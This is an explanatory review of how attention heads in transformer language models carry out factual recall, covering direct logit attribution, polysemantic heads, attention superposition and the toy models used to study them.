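# Polysemantic attention heads and the localisation of factual recall in language models

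## Attention heads, features and factual recall: the terms needed

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text and computes a score for each possible next word or word fragment. A large model has many attention heads, which do part of this work by moving information from some places in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have often described individual heads by a single job, such as copying a name or supplying a country. But some heads, called polysemantic, do several largely unrelated jobs. This complicates the claim that a given head recalls facts about a given subject, or that it answers one kind of question, such as which country a building is in.

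### One prompt through a transformer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" to Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with about 2.8 billion parameters. The model ranked "Italy" above every other continuation. Other transformer language models go from text to ranking in much the same steps.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From there on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and point out that every layer changes it only by adding something to it.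 If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. It reads the vector at that position, passes it through a large set of units called neurons, and adds the result back at the same position. An MLP has no access to any other token. Attention heads do, and they are the only parts of the model that move information between positions.

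Through attention, a position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones, so the vectors at "Colosseum" are the same whether the rest of the sentence concerns the building's country, city or age. The prediction, however, depends on the vector at the last token, "of", a word unrelated to the Colosseum. Attention heads therefore have to carry what the model has computed about the Colosseum to that position.

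After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at "of" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added and the unembedding is linear, each logit, such as the one for "Italy", is also a sum of contributions from each head and MLP. LayerNorm, a normalisation step just before the unembedding, complicates this decomposition, but Chughtai and colleagues treat it as a scaling factor. Calculating one component's contribution to the logits in this way is called direct logit attribution.

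### What a single head adds

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the vector at each available position by a value matrix $W_V$, which compresses it to a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It takes a weighted average of these short vectors. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which expands the result to the full width of the residual stream. Written as one formula, the output of the head at position $i$ is

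$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. For a given $i$, the weights are positive and add up to one. In the Colosseum prompt, the $i$ of interest is the position of "of", and $j$ runs over every position from "Fact" through "of". Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the layer's attention output is the sum of their outputs.

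The weights come from a comparison between the two positions:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's short vectors. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, $W_K$ turns the vector at each source position into a key, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight.

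A head consists of two circuits. The QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, built from $W_O$ and $W_V$, determines what the head writes, given the position it attends to. The two have separate weights and can serve different purposes. A head may use a complex rule to select a position and then copy the information there, or it may always attend to the same position and heavily transform the information it reads.

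The separation also limits what one head can do without error. Elhage and colleagues give an example from models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its output depends only on "keep", so it has to make "mind" and "bay" more likely together, which also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Another part of the model has to correct these errors.

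For studying factual recall, the formula's most useful property is that it is a sum over source positions. If we record the attention weights from one run of the model and hold them fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors $x_j$ and splits into one term for each source token. Multiplying each term by $W_U$, with the LayerNorm scaling, gives that token's share of the head's effect on any logit. Chughtai and colleagues introduced this refinement of direct logit attribution and applied it to head 22 in layer 23 of Pythia-2.8b (L23H22). On the Colosseum prompt, the head adds 1.257 to the logit of "Italy". The subject tokens, "The Colosseum", contribute 0.960 of this, the relation tokens, "is in the country of", contribute 0.304, and the prefix contributes −0.007.

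These figures show where the head read its information, which may not be where the information originated. An earlier head may already have copied something about the Colosseum to the position of "country", in which case L23H22 would get a fact about the subject from a relation token. Chughtai and colleagues found considerable copying of this kind and warn that the split could mislead in longer texts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens. Fixing the attention weights also hides some of the relation's influence. The words "country of" can change how strongly a head attends to "Colosseum", but the whole effect of that change is counted in the subject's column.

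### Features, and units with several jobs

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, with the activations extending further in that direction the more strongly the property holds. A unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, is monosemantic if one description fits its behaviour across ordinary text, and polysemantic if it does two or more unrelated things. The idea is easiest to see in neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single MLP neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

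A clear example of a polysemantic head comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Earlier work at the company found a head in an early layer that helps track the width of the current line by attending from one newline to a previous one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied the same head on ordinary text and found two other behaviours. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret".

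How unrelated the head's three behaviours are depends partly on how they are described. The tokenizer splits both years and long words in two, so a reader could describe the head's behaviour on both as "look back to the earlier piece". Newlines are harder to describe this way, so Luger and colleagues also checked the head's internal activations. These formed a separate cluster for each behaviour, which made the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or units, causing interference between the features.

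### Facts as triples

Work on factual recall usually writes a fact as a triple $(s, r, a)$ of a subject, a relation and an attribute. The Colosseum prompt supplies the subject $s$ = Colosseum and the relation $r$ = is in the country of, and the model has to produce the attribute $a$ = Italy. Chughtai and colleagues add two sets of attributes, which make it possible to describe wrong answers as well as right ones:

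- $S$ contains the attributes that are true of the subject under some relation or other. For the Colosseum these include "Rome", "ancient" and "ruins".
- $R$ contains the attributes that would answer the relation for some subject or other. For "is in the country of" these are the countries.

The right answer lies in both $S$ and $R$, but wrong answers can too. Cristiano Ronaldo comes from Portugal but has played in Spain, so "Spain" is both a fact about him and a possible answer to the question of which country he comes from. A model that relied only on the overlap of $S$ and $R$ would therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.

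The two sets give a first view of how Pythia-2.8b arrives at its answers. The table shows where several attributes rank among the model's predictions for the next token. The ranks come from Chughtai and colleagues, who count from zero, but are renumbered here to start at 1.

| Subject, and what the prompt asks for | Answer | Other attributes in R | Other attributes in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum: its country | Italy, 1st | Albania, 2nd; Egypt, 14th; Greece, 16th | Rome, 3rd; ancient, 34th; ruins, 98th |
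| Stephen Hawking: his university | Cambridge, 1st | Edinburgh, 2nd; Manchester, 3rd; Oxford, 4th | CBE, 31st; England, 32nd; cosmology, 47th |
| Michael Jordan: his league | NBA, 1st | NFL, 10th; PGA, 14th; NHL, 35th | United States, 7th; USA, 24th; Chicago Bulls, 40th |

A language model asked which country the Colosseum is in may rank Italy first but also give high scores to Albania, a country with no link to the building, and Rome, which is linked to the building but is not a country. Chughtai and colleagues favour the explanation that some components raise the scores of countries in general, largely regardless of the building, while others raise the scores of facts about the building, largely regardless of the question. Italy ranks first because both kinds of component raise its score. They classify the attention heads involved as subject heads, relation heads or mixed heads, according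 to which tokens a head's contribution to the answer comes from.

The ranks are only suggestive on their own. "Rome" and "Italy" are so closely associated that promoting one may also promote the other, which would put "Rome" near the top without any separate mechanism. "CBE" is harder to explain that way, since an honour has little to do with the name of a university, but it ranks only 31st. The dataset is also small, with 106 prompts over ten relations. The lists for $S$ and $R$ came from GPT-4 with manual filtering, so they are samples of the two sets.

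In an influential study of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) describe factual recall in three stages. First, in subject enrichment, MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. For the Colosseum, the resulting vector would encode Italy, Rome, ruins and other attributes before the model has processed any question. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers attend from the last token to the enriched subject, extract the attribute that fits the relation and write it where the unembedding can use it. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in attention layers for about 70 per cent of correct predictions, so the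 account describes the usual route but not necessarily the only one.

### Three things that "localisation" can mean

Localising a fact in a model means saying which parts are responsible for it. The word can refer to at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

A claim about **storage** concerns which weights hold a fact. If Pythia-2.8b can name the country of the Colosseum, something in its parameters links the Colosseum to Italy. That link could sit in a few neurons, across many MLP layers, or in the OV circuits of heads. Geva and colleagues found signs of storage both in the early MLPs and in the heads, some of which encode hundreds of links between subjects and attributes.

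A claim about **transport** concerns the components that carry the attribute to the answer on a particular prompt. These components need not store the attribute. A head that copies whatever country is encoded at the attended position will deliver "Italy" for the Colosseum without holding any fact about Italy in its weights. Geva and colleagues say that their main intervention, which blocks attention between chosen positions, tests where critical information travels, not where it is located. They drew this distinction partly because Hase and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that editing weights can change a fact even when the edits are outside the places where standard tracing methods locate it. If tracing had found the only place of storage, edits elsewhere should have been much less successful.

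The most ambitious of the three claims is **specificity**, that a component serves one subject or one relation and nothing else. Most people would take "the Colosseum head" or "the country head" to mean this, but specificity does not follow from either of the other claims.

Head L23H22 contributes 1.257 to the logit of "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt, which is good evidence that it carries the answer there. But it also contributes 1.589 to "France" when the subject is the Eiffel Tower and 1.106 to "India" when it is the Taj Mahal, so it is not specific to the Colosseum. It might still be specific to the relation "is in the country of". To find out what such heads do more widely, Chughtai and colleagues collected the tokens these heads favour most strongly over 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, a large set of factual statements. For L23H22, the list mixes countries such as "France" and "Mexico"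 with languages and nationalities such as "Chinese", "Finnish" and "Hispanic", so the head presumably also helps with questions about what language someone speaks. It could be described more broadly as a head for countries and the words that go with them, but each broadening makes it a less precise place to look for any one relation. CounterFact also consists entirely of factual prompts, so these results do not show what the head does in a recipe or a computer program.

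Another head, L13H31, matters for prompts about both countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it may actually deal with places, and that it matters for sports prompts because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". The head would then have one function rather than two, but this is an after-the-fact interpretation and they report no test of it.

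Heads with several functions weaken all three kinds of claim to some degree, but they weaken claims of specificity by far the most. The claim that L23H22 carries "Italy" to the end of the Colosseum prompt remains true whatever else the head does, as does the claim that a head's weights link the Colosseum to Italy. A claim of specificity also implies that the head does nothing unrelated on any other text, so a single unrelated function is enough to refute it.

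Researchers can easily miss such a job because of how they usually look for heads. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), they typically choose a set of tasks, look for the heads that matter on them, and name the heads after the tasks or the pattern they saw. The name therefore reflects the choice of task as much as the head. If researchers had found the line-width head of Claude Haiku 3.5 while studying dates, "year head" would have seemed a good name for it. Luger and colleagues conclude from their own cases and earlier ones that a head's behaviour on text in general rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

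Ablation means removing a head and measuring how much worse the model performs. If the head has several functions, removing it disrupts all of them at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that ablation may therefore show that a head is important without showing what it does. Suppose a model gets worse at naming the country a building is in after a head is removed. The head may have supplied the country, or it may have done something more general that the model needs before it can recall anything about the building, such as joining the pieces of long names. Only a comparison with other subjects, relations and kinds of text can distinguish these cases. The head's specificity will normally be a matter of degree, since a head can matter a great deal for countries and a little for many other things.

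The head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into small components without regard to the boundaries between heads, reports that components in attention layers usually span more than one head. If recall of countries works the same way, a search for a country-specific head could fail even in a model that has a country-specific mechanism, because the mechanism would be spread across parts of several heads that also serve other functions.

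## Why one head might do several jobs: theory and toy models

The line-width head of Claude Haiku 3.5 also joins the halves of years and the pieces of long words, three jobs with no obvious connection. Most attempts to explain such heads start from superposition, which researchers first worked out for neurons. The idea only partly applies to heads because a head, unlike a neuron, has room for several separate jobs.

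### Superposition in neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and others studied how very small networks represent artificial features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* restates the main finding that a simple network can represent more features than it has neurons when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Imagine a network with two dimensions and five features to represent. It assigns each feature $k$ a direction, the unit vector $u_k$, and its activation $x$ is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength $f_k$. A later layer reads feature $k$ by taking the dot product with $u_k$:

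$$u_k \cdot x = f_k + \sum_{l \neq k} f_l\,(u_k \cdot u_l).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but two dimensions allow only two such directions. The best arrangement spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. A threshold of 0.4 then picks out the right feature. The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbours occur together. Their directions partly cancel, so each has a reading of only 0.19, while the feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The threshold then excludes both features that are present and includes one that is absent.

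Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, only about one in fifty of the inputs that contain any of the five features will contain more than one. The network can therefore represent three extra features and make only an occasional mistake. If the features were common, mistakes would be frequent, and the network would perform better by representing two features well and ignoring the rest.

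Superposition also makes single units look polysemantic. If one of the five features in the example points along the horizontal axis, a researcher who recorded only the activation's horizontal coordinate would see it change for all five. Each feature still has its own direction in the plane, but neither axis corresponds to just one feature.

### Heads can write in many directions

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has only 32 heads, and predicting text presumably requires far more than 32 ways of moving information between tokens. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models may therefore compress many behaviours into few heads. Under this hypothesis, called attention superposition, the natural units of an attention layer are attentional features. Each feature has a single function but may span several heads, which it shares with other features.

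Luger and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the analogy with neurons has a gap. A neuron's output is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, differing only in length. A later layer cannot tell from this neuron alone which one was in the text. Other neurons have to provide that information, which is superposition by definition.

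A head has no such restriction. What it writes depends on the vector it reads, through the matrix $W_O W_V$. Suppose this matrix has three parts:

$$W_O W_V = b_1 a_1^{\top} + b_2 a_2^{\top} + b_3 a_3^{\top},$$

where the reading directions $a_1, a_2, a_3$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions $b_1, b_2, b_3$. If the attended position contains only something along $a_1$, the head writes only along $b_1$, and likewise for the other two. Later layers can tell the three jobs apart by looking at this head alone. The QK circuit can have separate parts in the same way, so that each kind of query matches its own kind of key. Such a head is polysemantic without superposition.

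The length of the head's short vectors, often 64 or 128, limits how many directions it can use. Luger and colleagues speculate that most attentional features might need only two to six dimensions, in which case one head could hold ten or more without overlap. They allow that some features may need nearly the whole width of a head. They have not determined whether superposition is involved in the line-width head.

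Even with spare dimensions, a head can do several jobs only if the attended token carries the information needed to tell them apart. Extra dimensions would not help the head that fails to distinguish "keep … in mind" from "keep … at bay", because it reads the same vector in both cases. Two jobs that apply at the same position also compete for attention, so one head is much better suited to jobs that rarely coincide, like measuring a line and completing a year.

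Luger and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe two polysemantic neurons that did not depend on other neurons, in one-layer models they trained with a penalty that kept neuron activations sparse. One neuron responded to "'s" after "it", to a slash after "and", and to "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron indicated which case applied, but the model could still make predictions specific to each because it combined the neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream.

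Another model discarded the residual stream and kept only the output of the MLP. One of its neurons fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the activation to tell them apart. A softmax makes this possible. If a neuron with activation $x$ gives three answers the logits $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$, the first answer wins at $x=1$, the second at $x=2$ and the third at $x=3$. Discarding the residual stream severely limited the model's performance, so this arrangement may be rare in ordinary models. Neither exception affects the point about heads.

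The word "polysemantic" can thus describe quite different arrangements. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two claims in its statement of attention superposition: one unit of attention may span several heads, and one head may include several units. Either can be true without the other. The table illustrates this for a layer with two heads and up to three jobs, A, B and C.

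| Arrangement | Example | Effect of removing head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One head has several jobs | Head 1 does A and B; head 2 does C | A and B fail, C survives |
| One job spans several heads | Heads 1 and 2 each do part of A and nothing else | A becomes weaker or fails |
| Both at once | A, B and C all draw on both heads | All three may suffer, and one job may produce another job's answer |

Studying heads one at a time can still work if several jobs share a head without superposition, as long as researchers look at enough kinds of text to find all the jobs. But if jobs are also spread across heads, even a complete description of one head may be misleading.

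### Three tasks in two heads

Chughtai and colleagues give a small theoretical example with both kinds of sharing. Two heads, X and Y, have to produce answer A in context A, B in context B and C in context C. Head X is active in contexts A and B, where it adds 1 to A's logit, adds 2 to B's and subtracts 2 from C's. Head Y is active in contexts A and C, where it adds 1 to A's logit, subtracts 2 from B's and adds 2 to C's.

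| Context | Head X adds to (A, B, C) | Head Y adds to (A, B, C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, −2) | (1, −2, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 2, −2) | inactive | (1, 2, −2) |
| C | inactive | (1, −2, 2) | (1, −2, 2) |

The right answer has the highest total in every context. The extra point for A in contexts B and C is interference. If these were the only three possible tokens, B would get a probability of about 72 per cent in context B, and A would get 27 per cent. Multiplying all the outputs by five raises B above 99 per cent, so interference need not lower the right answer's probability much.

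Neither head promotes A most strongly in any context, so a researcher who listed each head's top tokens would find a head for B, a head for C and no head for A. If the researcher ablated head X in context A, head Y's output would remain and the model would answer C. This would suggest that X supplies A and Y supplies C, when in fact both heads contribute equally to A.

In this example, each head has one fixed output, as a neuron does. A real head could write A in one context and B in another, as long as it read different information in each. Interference would be unavoidable only if the attended tokens did not distinguish the contexts, or if the jobs needed more dimensions than the head has. The pressure towards superposition is therefore probably weaker for heads than the example suggests.

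Chughtai and colleagues chose factual recall because they hoped to find real cases of superposition there. Models likely know many more kinds of facts than they have heads. If information about the relation reaches the last token first, as Geva and colleagues describe, it could activate a particular combination of heads there, such as one combination for capitals and another for currencies. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the models did not rely on this movement of relation information enough to support that explanation. Their result, from a small set of prompts, is evidence against one way superposition might occur in recall, but does not rule out others.

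More generally, they note that several heads often seem to do the same thing on a given task, which hints that the heads may work as a unit. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", several "name mover" heads raise the logit of "Mary", while "negative name mover" heads lower it. It would be strange for a model to learn two separate mechanisms that oppose each other, but less strange if all these heads formed a single unit whose parts partly cancel. Duplicate heads are weak evidence for this, though. Chughtai and colleagues themselves find that models often add up several independent contributions to reach an answer, which would also produce heads with similar effects.

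### Toy models of skip-trigrams

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan made the first attempt to produce attention superposition in a trained network, which they reported in Anthropic's May 2023 update. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and this one did not hold up well.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were more common than chance. A skip-trigram, written [A] … [B] → [C], is a pattern in which C tends to follow the current token B if A occurred somewhere earlier, as in "keep … in mind". All the skip-trigrams in the experiment began with the same token, so the "keep" problem arose for any head that attended to it. When a task had more skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the trained models spread each skip-trigram over at least two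 heads. The researchers took this as a reason to be cautious about studying any head in isolation.

At that point they did not understand how the models solved the task. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports a follow-up by Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah, who studied a simpler model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no loss at all. Take [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]:

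- The predicting head always attends to the current token and assumes that [0] has occurred. It raises [4] after [1], and [5] after [2].
- The cancelling head attends to [0] if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no [0], it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the predicting head's output.

If [0] is present, the prediction stands. Otherwise the two outputs cancel, and all tokens correctly remain equally likely. Each additional skip-trigram needs only another entry in both heads' OV circuits, not another head. The model therefore never had the shortage of heads that was supposed to force it into superposition.

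The task is better described as two functions, predicting and cancelling, each of which can have its own head. It was a mistake to count skip-trigrams as the units of the task, and the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for what they had found. The trained models, however, divided the skip-trigrams between the heads instead of giving each function its own head. Training can therefore mix jobs across heads even when an equally good solution would keep them apart.

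Other researchers tried to undo the mixing by training a replacement for the attention layer, a gated attention block, with twice as many heads. Each head has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention weights. They trained the block to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty when several heads opened their gates for the same pair of positions. In one test, the original layer had four heads and had learned five skip-trigrams. Four of these each had their own head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each skip-trigram depended on a single head, and the model still ranked the right answer first when the researchers removed any or all of the other heads.

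They knew in advance which five patterns to look for, and nobody knows this in a language model. They did little to check whether the block computes its output the way the original did, or whether eight ordinary heads without gates would have separated the patterns equally well. The penalty applies only to heads in one layer that connect the same two positions, so it may miss jobs that span heads in other ways. The July result also makes it doubtful that separate skip-trigrams are the units a decomposition should recover.

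### When the answer depends on a token the head does not read

Another toy model resembles factual recall because its answer depends on two pieces of information at different positions. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, and ends in 0. The correct continuation depends on which two signals occurred, regardless of order. The two signals can be the same, so there are ten possible pairs and ten answers.

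The current token is always 0, so the "keep" problem does not arise, which is why the task is called "OV-coherent". The difficulty is that a head attending to 3 should help produce one answer if the other signal is 4 and a different answer if it is 1, but the head reads nothing from the other signal.

A one-layer model with two heads learned to solve the task perfectly. Each head ranked the signals and attended to the highest-ranked one present. Head X ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1, and head Y ranked them 1, 4, 3, 2. If X attends to 3, the sequence contains no 2, because X would have attended to that instead. The head's OV circuit can therefore leave out the pair 2 and 3. The table gives an idealised version of the answers each head supports, writing 34 for the pair 3 and 4.

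| Attended signal | Pairs supported by head X | Pairs supported by head Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 12, 22, 23, 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 23, 33 |
| 4 | 14, 44 | 24, 34, 44 |

For the signals 3 and 4, head X attends to 3 and supports the answers 13, 33 and 34. Head Y attends to 4 and supports 24, 34 and 44. Only 34 gets support from both. For each of the ten pairs, the right answer is the only one that both heads support.

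Someone studying one head's attention and output would find that X responds to 3 by promoting three answers, two of them wrong. They would probably miss that 23 is not among them because 2 ranks higher. Luger and colleagues raise this possibility for real heads, which can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A's keys higher scores. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads do this, because they have so far examined one pair of positions at a time, which does not show how keys compete.

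The task has a familiar weakness as a model of superposition, because one head can solve it if its short vectors have at least four dimensions. The head attends equally to both signals, keeps each in its own dimension, and adds to the score of every pair that contains it. If the weight is 1.5 for a repeated pair and 1 for a mixed pair, the signals 3 and 4 give 34 a total of 1 and give 33 and 44 only 0.75 each. Two 3s give 33 a total of 1.5 and every other pair at most 1. Two-head models nevertheless learned the ranking solution even when their heads had four or more dimensions. They also solved the task with one-dimensional heads, which is better evidence of real compression because the shortcut is unavailable there. Even then, the heads share one job, looking up pairs, so the model does little to explain why a head would take on unrelated jobs.

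### Five attentional features in two heads

Anthropic's toy model from January 2024 comes closest to the superposition seen in neurons. Anthropic defined five artificial attentional features, each with its own OV matrix $W^k$ and, for every sample, its own attention pattern $A^k$. The matrices and patterns were random, with most entries zero. The target was the summed output of all five features, with negative values set to zero.

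The model had to reproduce this target with two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned only a mixing matrix $M$, which combined them linearly into two patterns and combined the five OV matrices into two in the same way. Write $m_k$ for the two numbers that say how much of feature $k$ goes into each head. Multiplying out the two heads shows what the model computes at position $i$ before it removes negative values:

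$$\sum_{h=1}^{2} \sum_{j} \Big(\sum_{k} M_{hk} A^k_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{l} M_{hl} W^l\Big) x_j \;=\; \sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_{j} A^k_{ij}\, W^l x_j .$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the features themselves, and they are correct if each $m_k$ has length 1. The other terms are interference, in which the model attends where one feature would attend but writes what a different feature would write. The size of each interference term depends on a dot product of two directions, as in the neuron example.

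When the researchers plotted the five $m_k$ as points in the plane, the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also found that the OV matrices had to be sparse, as they tended to see no signs of superposition with dense ones. The formula suggests that this is because an interference term disturbs only a few entries of the output when $W^l$ is mostly zeros, while a dense matrix spreads the error over all of them.

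Much of the result is built into the set-up. The researchers set the number of features at five and gave the model their attention patterns, so it never had to learn where to attend. An unrestricted linear mixture can also contain negative attention weights, which the softmax in a real head rules out. The sparsity requirement raises another doubt, because many heads copy whatever they find, which requires an OV circuit that passes on a lot of information. Still, the model shows that the mathematics of superposition can apply to heads and that training can find such a solution.

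Whether language models contain attention superposition remains in dispute. The following year, in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in an 18-layer transformer, though their test formed attention patterns in the same way as this toy model. He et al. found that about a quarter of the attention units they extracted from a language model spanned several heads. Both results depend on learned decompositions of attention layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Progress on Attention*, still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They also doubt that the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that occurs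 in real heads.

### Other reasons for polysemantic heads

Superposition saves parameters, but so does giving one head several jobs that don't interfere with each other. A head has a fixed number of dimensions, however few its job needs. If attending from "776" back to "1" takes only a few, the head can use the rest for other jobs. On this view, polysemantic heads would be common wherever simple jobs are common, even in a model without attention superposition.

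A head may sometimes take on several jobs by accident during training, with no benefit to the model. If two heads attend to the same positions with the same attention weights, the layer's output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices. Any job could move from one head to the other without changing the model's predictions, and the training loss would be the same for every division of jobs, apart from any penalty on large weights. Which head ends up with which job would then depend on the random starting weights. The skip-trigram models fit this explanation, since they mixed jobs that two heads could have kept apart. But small models may exaggerate the effect. The July 2023 update also describes a different toy model whose puzzling behaviour turned out to be a failure of optimisation. Anthropic attributes the failure to the model's few dimensions and does not expect such failures to be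 nearly as common in realistic models. One way to test for accidents would be to train the same model several times from different starting weights. Chance would be a poor explanation if the same two jobs repeatedly ended up together in one head.

The jobs may also be related, with the head performing a single function that people lack a good description for. Chughtai and colleagues found that head L18H25 in Pythia-2.8b seemed to specialise in transport and consumables, yet it was among the more important heads for prompts about sports and countries. They believe the overlap is in the words. "Golf" is a car as well as a sport, "track" belongs to railways as well as athletics, and swimming is a way of travelling. In a different model, Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for answering multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that its one general job is to retrieve content the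 model has already marked as relevant, though they are not fully convinced.

This explanation can be stretched too far, since a vague enough description covers almost any two jobs. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", which is plausibly the single function of moving to the next item in a sequence. He and colleagues count them as polysemantic because they also take part in copying, forming acronyms and comparing numbers, which "next item" does not cover.

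Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to find weights for several new heads that each perform one of a polysemantic head's behaviours, then check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. If they do, that would be good evidence that the behaviours are separate in the model as well as in the researcher's description. The softmax makes this harder than dividing up a matrix, because each new head needs somewhere harmless to attend when its behaviour does not apply.

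## Single heads observed across ordinary text

The most direct way to find an attention head's different behaviours is to run the model on a broad sample of text, record where the head attends, and sort the attention patterns by behaviour. Researchers then use ablation to test whether each behaviour affects the model's predictions, since a head can attend strongly to a token without changing the prediction much.

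### One head in a four-layer model

In 2023, researchers applied this method to a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained on web text and code. They chose head 4 in layer 1 (head 1.4) because earlier work had found that it did different things in different parts of the same piece of code.

At each position, the head's attention weights over that position and all earlier ones form one row of its attention pattern. The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the training data, which gave about five million rows. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the pattern.

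Most often, the head attended to the last few tokens. In the next largest group of rows, it attended to the markers at the beginning and end of a text. The researchers counted these rows as inactive, since a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is useful. Some rows mixed attention to recent tokens with induction, in which a head attends from a token to whatever followed an earlier copy of it. If "Jane Smith" occurs early in a text, an induction head attends from the next "Jane" to "Smith", which helps the model predict "Smith" again.

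A large share of rows matched none of the definitions. At the two tokens consisting of a line break followed by three or seven spaces, which are common in code, about 87 per cent of rows were unclassified. Looking through examples, the researchers noticed that the head often attended from one line's indentation to an earlier, deeper indentation. They believe this explains most of the unclassified rows at those two tokens, but they did not count how many.

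To test three of the behaviours, they wrote code prompts in which each behaviour should help the model predict an obvious next token. They then forced the head to attend only to the beginning-of-text marker at the position where the behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first: normal, ablated | Mean probability of correct token: normal, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
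| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions in the prompts made little difference. In the previous-token prompts, the model still usually ranked the correct token first, but that token's probability fell by more than half, so the 80 per cent figure understates the effect.

These results are good evidence that the model uses the head in all three situations. They are weaker evidence of how important each behaviour is in ordinary code, because every prompt came from one of three templates with only a few words changed. The descriptions of the behaviours are still based on the attention patterns, since ablation shows only that the head matters.

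The same token can trigger different behaviours in the head. In the test prompts, an indented line break led to induction in one case and to the deeper-indentation behaviour in another. The head's behaviour must also depend on something else in the context, but the researchers made no real progress on explaining how.

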